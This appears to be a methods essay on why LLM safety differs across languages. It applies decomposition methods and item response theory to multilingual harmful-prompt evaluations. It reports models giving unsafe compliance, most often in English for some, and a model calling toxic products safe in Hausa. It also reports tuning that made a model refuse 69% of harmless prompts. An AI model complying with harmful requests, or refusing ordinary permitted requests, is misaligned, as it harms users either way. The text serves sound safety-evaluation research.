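*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) provides evidence that partly separates safety-tuning coverage from pretraining data. It compares four models with copies altered to remove their refusal mechanism, and calls the difference in unsafe-response rate the "safety gain". Thai is the only one of the five non-English languages tested that Llama 3.3 officially supports, and it had a slightly higher safety gain than the others. Chinese has far more text online than Thai, so this result fits an effect of coverage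 better than one of data. But it is one language in one model, and official support may involve more than safety tuning.

Singlish, the creole of Singapore, combines English with elements of Chinese, Malay and Tamil. It is close to English but has little text of its own. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tuned SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages, on 25,000 examples built from posts on Singaporean forums. Half of the prompts were harmful.

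| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful prompts | 9.3% | 99.6% |
| Toxic responses to harmful prompts | 50.5% | 8.7% |
| Refused harmless prompts | 0.2% | 1.0% |

SEA-Lion could already tell harmful Singlish from harmless Singlish well enough to learn when to refuse, presumably because much of what it knew about English carried over. Scarce text did not prevent it from learning this. Tuning might have less effect on other prompts, since the test and training material came from the same forums. The experiment also doesn't show that a lack of Singlish coverage in safety tuning had caused a safety gap, because SEA-Lion had no explicit safety tuning in any language beforehand and there was no matched English test.

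Toxic responses fell by 83%. The paper's abstract gives the reduction in toxicity as 99%, but that figure matches the rise in refusals. The tuned model refused nearly all harmful requests, so most of the 8.7% of responses that the toxicity classifier still flagged must be refusals, perhaps ones that repeated an offensive word.

The third case is a language that the model can't read, but for which the developer supplies as much safety data as for English. The model might learn nothing from the data. Or it might learn to refuse every request in that language, which would cut the unsafe-response rate to zero but make the model useless to the language's speakers. Excessive refusal can occur even in a language that the model reads fairly well. When Lim and colleagues tuned SEA-Lion with a method that used only harmful prompts, it refused 69% of harmless ones. Measuring the effect of coverage therefore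 also requires measuring how often the model refuses harmless requests. If the tuning achieves nothing useful, capability and coverage are arguably both causes, because the speakers would need both.

### Why the order of the changes matters

A hypothetical model illustrates the difficulty. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that the amount of text in a language determines the model's capability in it, which leaves only pretraining data and safety-tuning coverage to separate. The table gives the model's unsafe-response rate in one language for each combination of the two.

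| | No safety-tuning coverage | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Little text | 30% | 25% |
| Much text | 70% | 5% |

The language starts at 30%, with little pretraining text and no safety-tuning coverage. English has plenty of both and is at 5%, a gap of 25 points. When a language has little text, the model often fails to produce anything useful, harmful or not, and safety tuning barely helps. If the language has plenty of text but no coverage, the model is fluent in it but lacks protection against harmful requests.

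If the developer adds the text first, the rate rises from 30% to 70%, so data contributes −40 points towards closing the gap. Coverage then lowers the rate from 70% to 5% and contributes +65. If coverage comes first, it lowers the rate from 30% to 25% and contributes only +5, and data then lowers it from 25% to 5% and contributes +20. Both calculations are correct and add up to 25 points, but whether more text makes the language safer depends on which change comes first.

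The disagreement arises because the two causes interact, meaning the effect of each depends on the level of the other. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an extreme example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two together cure a disease. Neither has any effect without the other, so there is no natural way to say what share of the cure is due to each.

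One response is to report the interaction as a separate term. Starting from the language as it is, data alone contributes −40 and coverage alone +5, a total of −35. The gap is +25, so the interaction must be +60, the largest of the three terms. Biewen (2014), in *A general decomposition formula with interaction effects*, favours this kind of split because other methods can hide the interaction. Leaving it out here would omit the most useful fact in the table, that text and tuning work well only together.

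Interaction also complicates comparing models with and without safety tuning. Yoon and colleagues argue that comparing the two versions in the same language removes any difference in capability that existed before tuning. This removes the difference in starting level, but the gain from tuning can still depend on how much text the language has. In the hypothetical model, full coverage raises safety by 5 points in a language with little text and by 65 points in one with much text. A researcher who saw only those gains might conclude that the developer had neglected the first language, even though both received the same tuning.

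The order can affect the training itself as well as the accounting. Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that teaching a safety-tuned model a new language can weaken its refusals, even if all the new text is harmless. Adding text after safety tuning might therefore produce a different model from adding it before. The table doesn't show this difference because it gives one rate for each combination, regardless of the order of training.

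### The Shapley average

Economists often deal with order dependence by averaging over all the possible orders. The method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players, and Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, applied it to the study of inequality. In the example there are two orders:

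data = (−40 + 20) / 2 = −10

coverage = (65 + 5) / 2 = +35

With two causes, the average gives each cause half of the interaction. Data gets −40 + 30 = −10 points and coverage gets 5 + 30 = 35 points, which add up to the gap of 25 points. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that only this method has in combination: the contributions add up to the total, they don't depend on the order in which the analyst lists the causes, a cause that never changes the outcome gets zero, and contributions to a sum of outcomes are the sums of the separate contributions.

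Using the average means that two analysts with the same four rates will reach the same answer, and neither can choose the order that suits their argument. But nothing about language models requires splitting the interaction equally. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes giving the orders unequal weights when the causal sequence is known. Pretraining comes before safety tuning, and putting all the weight on that order gives −40 for data and +65 for coverage. For a developer who has a finished model and wants to know how much adding safety examples would change its safety, the answer is +5.

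Audoly and colleagues warn that negative contributions can mislead, and the value of −10 is also easy to misread. In this example, no change in the amount of text raises the unsafe-response rate by 10 points. More text raises the rate by 40 points without safety-tuning coverage and lowers it by 20 points with coverage.

Even the sign of the data component depends on the scale of measurement. *A proposal for capturing interaction and effect modification using DAGs* notes that interaction always depends on the scale. In log-odds, the gap between 30% and 5% is 2.10, and the Shapley average gives +0.08 to data and +2.02 to coverage, so data now narrows the gap slightly instead of widening it. Coverage dominates on both scales, which is a safer conclusion than any about the sign of the data component.

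Treating capability as a third cause makes the analysis harder, because there are then six orders to average and eight versions of the model to measure. Some of these versions are barely conceivable, such as one that has learned from far more text without becoming more capable. Guillermo Owen extended the method so that causes that change together can be grouped. An analyst could group data with capability, compare the group with safety-tuning coverage, and then divide the group's share between data and capability if the two can be varied separately.

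### Script, tokenization and local harms

Some influences on safety, such as script, don't fit any of the three components. *Minionese* includes transliterated prompts, which keep the language but change the writing system, and finds that their success depends on the script. People commonly write several South Asian languages in both a native script and the Latin alphabet, so a single figure for the amount of text in such a language can hide a large difference between the two. According to Shani and colleagues, writing a low-resource language in a script the model knows well can also improve the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

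Tokenization affects how much a model learns from a given amount of text. An analyst could count its effects under capability, but the fix would be a better tokenizer, which requires no new text or safety examples. Languages also share a model's limited capacity. Shani and colleagues describe how training on very different languages can make a model worse at some of them if it is too small to handle them all. Adding text in one language may therefore change safety in others. If English is one of them, the safety gap between English and the first language would reflect changes in both.

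Cultural differences are harder to assign to one of these causes. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that drew unusually unsafe responses in a particular language, after allowing for the model, the language as a whole and the prompt's difficulty in English. These prompts were concentrated in categories of physical harm such as theft and weapons. Bad translations produced some of the worst cases, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation. Native speakers identified culturally specific ideas in some of the correctly translated prompts, so culture is a plausible part of the explanation, though Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown this.

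Some harms have no English equivalent. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A developer could reproduce every example in the English safety dataset in Hausa without mentioning those products. A test on matched prompts would also miss them, because nobody would have written a prompt about them in English.

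## Splitting the gap by regression: the Oaxaca-Blinder method

Kitagawa's method splits a safety gap into lost refusals and changed answers, but weak capability could cause either. To estimate how much of the gap is associated with weak capability, an analyst has to measure capability and estimate how strongly safety varies with it. Economists have a standard method for this, which they developed to study differences in pay.

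### The original problem of wage gaps

Suppose men earn more than women and also have more years of work experience. Part of the pay gap may reflect the difference in experience, and part may arise because employers reward the same experience differently for men and women. Two papers from 1973 introduced a way to separate these two parts. Oaxaca's *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets* compared men and women. Blinder's *Wage Discrimination* also compared white and Black men, and attributed 70% of the race gap and 100% of the sex gap to discrimination.

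The method starts with a separate regression line for each group:

men's wage = a_m + b_m × experience

women's wage = a_w + b_w × experience

The slope *b* is the extra pay that goes with each year of experience, and the intercept *a* is the predicted pay of someone with none. A line fitted by least squares always passes through the group's averages. If X_m and X_w are the average years of experience, the gap in average wages is therefore exactly

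gap = (a_m + b_m × X_m) − (a_w + b_w × X_w)

The next step brings in a wage that nobody earned, namely what the men's line predicts for someone with the women's average experience, a_m + b_m × X_w. Subtracting this wage and adding it back leaves the gap unchanged but divides it into two parts:

explained part = b_m × (X_m − X_w)

unexplained part = (a_m − a_w) + (b_m − b_w) × X_w

The explained part is the difference in experience, valued at the men's rate of pay. The unexplained part is how much more women would earn with their current experience if employers paid them on the men's scale. Many economists have read the unexplained part as a measure of discrimination.

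A three-part version values the difference in experience at the women's rate instead, and keeps the unexplained part as it is. These two no longer add up to the gap, and the remainder is an interaction:

part from experience = b_w × (X_m − X_w)

part from the pay scale = (a_m − a_w) + (b_m − b_w) × X_w

interaction = (b_m − b_w) × (X_m − X_w)

The interaction exists because women paid on the men's scale would also earn more from each extra year of experience. With several characteristics, each has its own slope, and the explained part is the sum of their contributions.

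*The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) applies the method to a Swiss survey of 1,434 workers. Men earned 31.2 francs on average and women 26.2, a gap of 0.173 in log wages. Differences in education, experience and time with the current employer explained 0.085 of the gap, or about half. Differences in the pay scale accounted for 0.083 and the interaction for 0.006.

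### A safety gap as the outcome

The algebra works for any two groups and any average, so the method can be adapted to safety gaps between languages. Wang and colleagues used it to study why American job advertisements came to involve fewer tasks that AI could speed up, and found that measured job characteristics explained about two-thirds of the decline.

The groups are two languages. The outcome is 1 if the response to a harmful prompt is unsafe and 0 if it isn't, so its average is the unsafe-response rate. The covariate, a characteristic that may explain the outcome, is the model's capability on a harmless version of the same prompt. For example, a tester could pair a request to forge a prescription with a request to explain what a prescription must contain, and grade the answer to the harmless request from 0 to 1. This gives each harmful prompt a capability score in each language.

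Suppose that a model's average capability is 0.9 in English and 0.5 in some target language, and that the regressions give

English: unsafe-response rate = 0.60 − 0.60 × capability

target language: unsafe-response rate = 0.60 − 0.30 × capability

The average rates are 0.06 in English and 0.45 in the target language, a gap of 0.39. At a capability of 0.5, the English line predicts a rate of 0.30. Moving along that line from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore accounts for 0.24 of the gap, and the remaining 0.15 is the distance between the two lines at 0.5. But the analyst could equally move along the target language's line, which is half as steep.

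| | English line | Target language's line |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by capability | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Unexplained | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Gap | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Capability explains 62% or 31% of the gap, depending on which group's line is used. Economists call this the index number problem. The reference group is the one whose line is used to calculate how much of the gap the difference in the covariate explains.

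The two columns show a developer the effects of different changes. If the model became as capable in the target language as in English but otherwise behaved there as it does now, its unsafe-response rate would fall by 0.12, from 0.45 to 0.33. If it instead kept its present capability but behaved as it does in English at that level of capability, the rate would fall by 0.15, from 0.45 to 0.30, as shown in the English column. The separate effects of the two changes add up to 0.27. The remaining 0.12 of the gap is the interaction, which the developer gets only by making both changes. These estimates assume that the regression lines describe what would happen if capability changed, which a regression can't establish by itself.

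### How the reference group can reverse the conclusion

Both columns at least agree that weak capability widens the gap. That agreement isn't guaranteed. The example has both lines starting at an unsafe-response rate of 60% when capability is zero, but a model that understands nothing rarely produces a harmful answer, as the Yoruba results of Anyanwu and colleagues showed. In a language that a model reads badly, its unsafe-response rate might rise with capability:

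target language: unsafe-response rate = 0.30 + 0.30 × capability

At a capability of 0.5, the rate is still 0.45 and the gap is still 0.39. With the English line, capability again explains 0.24 of the gap. With the new line, capability explains −0.12, because raising it to 0.9 would raise the rate to 0.57. From the same data, one analyst could report that weak capability causes most of the gap, and another that weak capability narrows the gap.

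Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in real data. They tried to explain the difference in death rates between men and women among about 3,400 intensive-care patients, using age, type of unit and admission measurements such as heart rate. They repeated the analysis on 139 subsets with five kinds of statistical model. The table counts the subsets in which the explained or the unexplained part changed sign when the reference group changed.

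| Model | Reversals | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN (a pretrained transformer) | 76 | 19 |

More flexible models made the problem worse. The counts warrant some caution because 100 of the subsets were random samples from the same patients, and a reversal counted as significant even if only one of the two estimates differed clearly from zero. One of the clearest cases was among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, where the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Differences on admission explained 2.1 points of that gap with women as the reference and −0.7 points with men as the reference, though the second figure was not clearly different from zero.

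Quintero and colleagues also proved that reversals don't disappear with more data. If the slopes in both groups were equally likely to take any value within the same range around zero, the explained part would change sign in half of all cases. It changed sign in only 11 of the 139 subsets with linear regression, probably because most things that endanger a man in intensive care also endanger a woman. We can be less confident that reversals would be rare for safety gaps, because capability helps a model both to recognise a harmful request and to carry it out, and the balance of these effects could easily differ between languages.

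#### Pooled coefficients

Economists have proposed several ways to avoid choosing a reference group, most of which compromise between the two lines. Cordelia Reimers averaged the two sets of coefficients. In the original example, this gives a slope of −0.45, so capability explains 0.18 of the gap. Jeremiah Cotton weighted the coefficients by the size of each group, which gives the same result as Reimers's average if the tester sends the same prompts in both languages.

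David Neumark instead fitted one regression to both groups together. Jann points out that if this regression doesn't include the group as a variable, the covariate's slope includes some of the difference between the groups that the covariate did not cause. Suppose that capability scores in the example have a standard deviation of 0.2 within each language. The pooled slope is then about −0.71, steeper than the line in either language, and capability appears to explain 0.285 of the gap, more than with either reference group. Jann recommends adding an indicator for the group, equal to 1 for one language and 0 for the other. The slope then returns to −0.45 and the explained part to 0.18.

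Quintero and colleagues object that these solutions replace one arbitrary choice with another. Neumark meant the pooled coefficients to approximate how employers would pay everyone if there were no discrimination, and other fields may have no such benchmark. It's hard to say what the equivalent would be for a language model. Averaging can also hide a reversal. In the version of the example with slopes of 0.24 and −0.12, the average is 0.06, which makes capability look almost irrelevant even though it matters a good deal in both languages. A Shapley average has the same weakness. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting the results for both reference groups, which requires no further regressions.

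### Yes-or-no outcomes, several covariates and categories

A straight line can predict impossible rates. If the English slope were −0.70 instead of −0.60, the predicted unsafe-response rate at full capability would be −10%. Since English rates are often close to zero, this is a practical problem for safety data. Robert Fairlie adapted the method to yes-or-no outcomes by replacing the line with a curve that stays between 0 and 1, usually from a logistic regression. The calculation has four steps:

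1. Fit the curve to the English responses.
2. Use it to predict the chance of an unsafe response for every English prompt, and average the predictions.
3. Put the capability scores from the target language through the same English curve, and average again.
4. Subtract the English average from the other. The result is the explained part, and the rest of the gap is unexplained.

The calculation uses every score rather than only the averages, because the average of a curve's predictions generally differs from its prediction at the average score. Vaidehi, Reddy and Banerjee (2020), in *Explaining Caste-Based Digital Divide in India*, applied Fairlie's method to survey data on nearly 350,000 people. They attributed more than half of the gap in computer and internet use between disadvantaged castes and other Indians to differences in education and income. The method still needs a reference group.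 In the hospital data, logistic regression produced about as many reversals as linear regression.

Another difficulty is that when researchers add covariates to a regression one at a time, the share of the gap attributed to each can depend on the order. Suppose an analyst fits a single regression to both languages, with an indicator for the target language whose coefficient is the remaining gap. Without covariates, the gap is 0.39. Adding capability reduces it to 0.17, and then adding the quality of each prompt's translation reduces it to 0.15, so capability seems to account for 0.22 and translation for only 0.02. If the analyst adds translation quality first, translation accounts for 0.11 and capability for 0.13. The two covariates overlap because the model tends to do better on well-translated prompts, and the regression attributes the overlap to whichever is added first.

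Jonah Gelbach's solution is to take every slope from the full regression, which includes all the covariates. Each covariate contributes its slope multiplied by the difference in its average between the languages. If the slope for capability is −0.45 and the averages differ by −0.4, capability contributes 0.18. If the slope for translation quality is −0.20 and the averages differ by −0.3, translation quality contributes 0.06. The contributions add up to the same 0.24 and don't depend on the order of the covariates. Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, note that the approach is based on the formula for omitted-variable bias, which shows how much a coefficient changes when a regression leaves out a variable. The approach avoids the choice of reference group by using one slope per covariate for both languages, so it ignores any difference between the languages'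 slopes. It also requires a linear regression. With curves like Fairlie's, the order in which an analyst switches the covariates usually matters again.

When a characteristic is divided into categories, as type of harm is, a regression leaves out one category and measures the others against it. The choice of omitted category doesn't affect the total explained and unexplained parts, but it does affect how the unexplained part is divided between characteristics. *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions* (Oaxaca, 2009) gives an example from the salaries of American professors. The gap between men and women was 26.6 log points (hundredths on the logarithmic scale), of which 9.0 were unexplained. Type of degree contributed −19.3 points to the unexplained part when the omitted category was professors without an advanced degree, but −1.1 points when it was those with a PhD.

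This affects safety comparisons that use the same prompts in both languages. Each type of harm then makes up the same share of the prompts in each language, so type of harm contributes nothing to the explained part. Its contribution to the unexplained part depends on which category is omitted. Suppose half of the prompts concern weapons, with a gap of 0.10, and half concern hate speech, with a gap of 0.50. The overall gap is 0.30. Type of harm contributes +0.20 if weapons is the omitted category and −0.20 if hate speech is.

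A common remedy is to force the categories' coefficients to sum to zero, which gives the same result as averaging over every possible omitted category. In this example the contribution becomes zero, which is consistent but not very informative, because the gap for hate speech is still five times as large. Fortin and colleagues consider the search for a general solution misguided and advise analysts to choose a meaningful comparison. Here it would be simpler to report the gap for each type of harm.

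Any covariate without a natural zero has the same problem. In the original example, the two lines have the same intercept, so the entire unexplained part, 0.15, comes from the difference in slopes. If the analyst instead measured how far each answer fell short of a perfect score, the intercepts would contribute 0.30 and the slopes −0.15. A claim that a model "makes worse use of its capability" in some language may therefore depend on where the scale starts.

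### Is the unexplained part the effect of safety tuning?

Capability accounts for 0.24 of the 0.39 gap. The other 0.15 can be attributed to missing safety-tuning coverage (the alignment component) only if four premises hold, and each could fail for ordinary reasons.

The method assumes **no omitted causes**, because the unexplained part includes the effect of everything the regression left out. Jann makes this point about discrimination. For languages, the omitted causes could include script, tokenization, translation errors, local meanings, and any effect of pretraining data that the capability scores miss. But Fortin and colleagues show that an unmeasured factor does not bias the overall split if it has the same distribution in both groups among cases with the same covariates. Matched prompts help meet this condition, because a blunt request should be about equally blunt in both languages.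 They don't help with tokenization, which inherently differs between the languages.

When this condition holds, Fortin and colleagues explain, the unexplained part is comparable to the effect of a treatment, such as joining a union, on those who received it. For languages, the "treatment" would be putting a prompt in the target language instead of English while capability stays the same. The estimate covers safety tuning together with everything else that differs between the two languages.

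**Comparable measurement.** An automated judge that misses more harmful answers in the target language than in English could remove most of the unexplained part. Suppose the judge catches 95% of harmful answers in English and 70% in the target language, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones in both. The measured rates in the original example become 0.10 and 0.34, and the gap shrinks from 0.39 to 0.24. The measured English slope is −0.54, so capability explains 0.22. Only 0.02 remains unexplained, and the analyst would conclude that safety tuning had reached the target language almost as well as English. Similarly, if the harmless prompts used to measure capability are badly translated, the model will seem less capable than it is, and the method will usually attribute too much of the gap to capability.

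**Overlap in capability.** The explained part of 0.24 relies on the English line's prediction for a capability of 0.5. If the model scores between 0.8 and 1.0 on every English prompt, there are no English responses near 0.5, and the prediction is a guess made by extending the line beyond the data. Fortin and colleagues state that, in general, no value of a covariate may occur in only one of the groups. For cases where this condition fails, they describe a method by Hugo Ñopo. It applies the usual split only where the groups overlap, and reports separately how much of the gap comes from members of either group who have no counterpart in the other. With little overlap, most of the gap would fall in those separate terms. That result would be awkward, but less misleading than a precise figure based on extrapolation. The problem is likely to be worst for the languages with the least text, which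 models often barely understand.

**No covariate should result from the cause under study.** Controlling for a covariate that does removes part of the cause's effect. The standard example is Derek Neal and William Johnson's *The Role of Premarket Factors in Black-White Wage Differences* (1996), which used scores on a US military aptitude test to examine the wage gap between Black and white workers. In a similar later analysis, Roland Fryer found that controlling for these scores reduced the gap in log wages by 72%.

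Whether to control for test scores depends on which discrimination the analyst wants to measure. Economists treat the test as a measure of skills people acquired before they entered the labour market, so unequal pay can't have caused the scores. That makes the scores a reasonable control when estimating how much employers' discrimination contributes to the pay gap. But Black children were more likely to attend worse schools and be in less demanding classes, partly because of earlier discrimination. An analyst who wants to measure the effect of discrimination as a whole would leave out the effect of that earlier discrimination by controlling for test scores.

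Whether to control for capability again depends on the cause being studied. If the cause is pretraining data, capability is a mediator, so controlling for it hides much of the effect. If the cause is safety tuning, controlling for capability is reasonable provided that the tuning didn't change it. But tuning can lower measured capability by making a model refuse harmless requests too. Suppose a model would score 0.625 on harmless prompts in the target language, but after clumsy tuning it refuses a fifth of those it could answer. Its measured capability would then be 0.5. Using the English line, capability would seem to explain 0.24 of the gap, although the true difference in ability accounts for only 0.165.

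The equivalent of a test taken before entering the labour market would be a capability test on the model before its safety tuning. A researcher could run one on models whose developers release that earlier version. These versions follow instructions poorly, so the test would need a few worked examples in each language.

### When the split has a causal reading

Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, set out when the explained part shows what would happen if someone removed a difference between groups. They returned to Fryer's data and noted that he had not allowed for childhood circumstances such as family income and the mother's education. These affect both test scores and later wages, so some of the apparent effect of test scores might have been an effect of growing up poor. The table shows their estimates for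 men, starting from a gap of 0.41 in log wages.

| Difference removed between the groups | Gap remaining | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood circumstances | 0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores | 0.14 | 66% |
| Both | 0.11 | 74% |
| Test scores, without allowing for childhood circumstances | 0.13 | 69% |

To estimate the effect of equalising test scores alone, they began with men from similar backgrounds, among whom equal scores would reduce the gap by 0.19. They then added the part of the effect of childhood circumstances that passes through test scores, about 0.08 out of 0.11. This correction only lowered Fryer's kind of estimate from 69% to 66%, though the remaining gap of 0.14 has a standard error of 0.10. The choice of measure mattered much more, as using years of education instead of test scores gave a 27% reduction in the gap. Measuring capability with multiple-choice questions instead of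 harmless versions of the prompts might change the result just as much.

For the explained part to have a causal reading, three conditions must hold:

- The analysis includes everything that affects both the covariate and the outcome.
- None of those common causes is itself a result of group membership or of an earlier covariate that the analyst also wants to equalise.
- The regression has the right form, including any interactions.

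In a safety study, the covariate would be capability, and the common causes would include the prompt's difficulty, the quality of its translation and the amount of pretraining text in the language. The second condition is a problem because the amount of text differs between languages and also determines much of the model's capability. Jackson and VanderWeele give more general formulas for such cases, but these still require measuring the common causes.

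The reading they defend is also narrower than the one behind the alignment component. It concerns how the gap would change if the covariate changed, and treats the unexplained part as the gap that would remain. If a gap of 0.27 remained after equalising capability, capability would not be the whole explanation. Attributing the 0.27 to safety tuning would require a measure of safety tuning.

### Why two languages can't reveal the effect of data volume

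With two languages and one model, the regression can't estimate the effect of the amount of pretraining text. Capability varies from prompt to prompt, but the volume of English text is the same for every English prompt. A regression on the English responses alone therefore can't estimate a slope for volume, and its effect becomes part of the intercept. Pooling the languages doesn't help, because volume then takes one value per language and carries the same information as the language indicator. The overlap condition also fails completely, because each volume occurs in only one language.

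Suppose that the model learned from a trillion tokens of English and 10 billion of the target language, a hundredfold difference, and that a gap of 0.15 (15 percentage points) in the unsafe-response rate remains after allowing for capability. If every tenfold increase in text lowers the rate by 7.5 points, volume accounts for the whole remaining gap. If more text has no effect, volume accounts for none of it, and safety-tuning coverage might account for all of it. If every tenfold increase raises the rate by 5 points, other causes must account for 25 points. All three accounts fit the data equally well, and testing more prompts would not distinguish them.

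Estimating the effect of data volume requires more languages, and the number of languages matters far more than the number of responses. A study that sends 300 prompts in each of ten languages has 3,000 responses but only ten values of data volume, one per language. Treating the 3,000 responses as independent makes the estimated effect of volume look far more certain than it is. Multilevel models address this problem.

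Even with many languages, volume and coverage are hard to separate, because both tend to be higher for widely used languages. This is partly due to commercial incentives, but translators and reviewers are also easier to find for these languages, and machine translation, which can produce safety data cheaply, works better where there is plenty of text to learn from. If the correlation between volume and coverage across languages were 0.9, the variance of each estimated effect would be 1 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times what it would be with no correlation. A study would then need roughly five times as many languages to reach the same precision.

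Imperfect measures make this worse. When two causes are closely correlated, a regression tends to attribute too much of the effect to the one measured more accurately. Researchers can at least estimate volume from web archives or a model's output, but for coverage they may know only whether the developer officially supports the language. A regression could therefore find a strong effect of volume and a weak effect of coverage even if coverage caused most of the gap.

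The most informative languages have plenty of pretraining text but no safety tuning, or little text but a good deal of tuning. Comparing models can also help, since two developers may use similar amounts of text in a language while only one includes that language in safety tuning.

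## Statistical models fitted across many models and languages

Zhang and colleagues compared the safety of many models in many languages, rather than one model in two languages, and fitted a statistical model with a separate term for each source of failure. Other researchers have run comparable analyses of general capability, factual recall and deceptive behaviour.

### Item response theory

The method Zhang and colleagues used, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It assumes that a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on how far the pupil's ability exceeds the question's difficulty. A logistic curve turns that difference, *x*, into a probability:

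logistic(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 88% if ability is two units higher. Nobody observes either quantity directly, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best account for a table of right and wrong answers. A question that only the best pupils get right receives a high difficulty, and a pupil who gets such questions right receives a high ability.

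Many versions also give each question a discrimination, a number that multiplies the difference and so sets how sharply the question separates stronger pupils from weaker ones. Raising the discrimination from 1 to 2 raises the chance of success from 73% to 88% for a pupil one unit above the difficulty, and lowers it from 27% to 12% for a pupil one unit below.

In the safety version, language models take the place of pupils, harmful prompts take the place of questions, and a safe response counts as correct. For prompt *i*, model *j* and language *L*:

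P(safe) = logistic(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

| Term | Meaning | One value for each |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | How safe the model is in English | Model |
| δ (delta) | How much safer or less safe the model is in this language | Model and language |
| β (beta) | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | Prompt |
| γ (gamma) | How much harder the language makes every prompt | Language |
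| τ (tau) | How much harder this prompt is in this language than γ predicts | Prompt and language |
| α (alpha) | The prompt's discrimination | Prompt |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there. Suppose a model has a θ of 3 and a prompt has a β of 0.5 and an α of 1. In English the difference is 2.5, and the model responds safely 92% of the time. If δ is −0.3, γ is 0.4 and τ is 1.0 in Swahili, the difference shrinks to 2.7 − 1.9 = 0.8, and the model responds safely 69% of the time.

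Zhang and colleagues sent the 315 harmful prompts from Deng and colleagues' study, in English and the same nine other languages, to 16 models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek). They ran most of the models at four levels of output randomness, which made 61 configurations, and sent every prompt to each configuration ten times, producing about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded each response from 1 (step-by-step help) to 5 (a clear refusal), and the researchers counted grades of 4 and 5 as safe.

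### Keeping the terms apart

The responses alone can't separate γ from τ. If every prompt becomes one unit harder in Swahili, γ could be 1 with every τ at zero, or γ could be zero with every τ at 1, and the predictions would be identical. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages as anchors and held their τ very close to zero. For the other 275, they used a horseshoe prior, which assumes that most values of τ are near zero and a few are large. The model then assigns a shift that affects most prompts to γ and the exceptions to τ.

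Choosing anchors is somewhat circular, because finding the prompts that hold steady requires a common scale, which the anchors are supposed to provide. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested their procedure on simulated responses. When equal numbers of prompts became harder and easier, at most 4% of the chosen anchors were wrong, even if half of all prompts had shifted. When half of the prompts shifted and all of those became harder, 60% of the anchors were wrong, which is worse than picking at random.

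The anchors do not separate γ from δ. Adding the same amount to a language's γ and to every model's δ in that language leaves every prediction unchanged, because one is subtracted from the other. In the Swahili example, raising both by 0.5 gives a δ of +0.2 and a γ of 0.9, and the difference is still 3.2 − 2.4 = 0.8. The model now appears safer in Swahili than in English rather than less safe, and Swahili appears harder than it did before. The choice between the two descriptions depends only on the prior assumptions about the size of each term.

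The published estimates seem to contain an example. Outside English, δ averages −0.26, which suggests that the models are less safe in other languages. But the rule Zhang and colleagues use to count prompts as harder than in English implies that γ is negative, which suggests that the other languages are easier. δ and γ therefore don't mean much when interpreted separately.

### Models that are least safe in English

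One of the main findings is visible in the raw rates, without the equation. In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model gave unsafe responses more often in English than in any other language. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 DeepSeek configurations and 2 of the 5 Claude configurations. GPT models often showed the familiar pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

Changing the randomness setting barely alters how safe a model is, so the 22 configurations are not independent cases. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, 6 of 16 models were least safe in English; 4 of the 16 are versions of Grok. The reversal also appeared on a second set of prompts, in 22 of 53 configurations, this time including 8 from GPT.

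A low unsafe-response rate outside English could mean that the model didn't understand the prompts, as was often the case in Yoruba. To check this for Grok, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to look for responses showing that Grok hadn't understood the language.

| Language | Unsafe responses | Failures to understand | Unsafe responses after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
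| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

Grok failed to understand only 2.2% of the prompts across the three low-resource languages, far too few to account for the reversal. The check was lenient because it counted any engagement with the topic as understanding, even if the model missed a detail of the request. But Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of responses from the reversed configurations and found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the other language.

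The wording of the prompts can't be the whole explanation, because every model received the same prompts and only some reversed. Wording may still contribute, since people wrote the prompts in English and they may work better in that language. The second set of prompts doesn't rule this out, because it was also first written in English.

Zhang and colleagues offer no mechanism. In a model that rarely refuses, greater capability in a language may make responses less safe, because the model can give more complete harmful answers in the language it knows best. Grok's versions without a reasoning step had the lowest values of θ in the study, and gave unsafe responses to 35% of prompts in English and 19% in Bengali. DeepSeek doesn't fit this account, because its unsafe-response rate was only about 3%, but at that rate its reversal involves only a handful of prompts.

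English presumably has more pretraining text and safety data than Bengali in all these models. At least one model is still least safe in English, which suggests that having more of both does not always make a language safer.

### How much mistranslation matters

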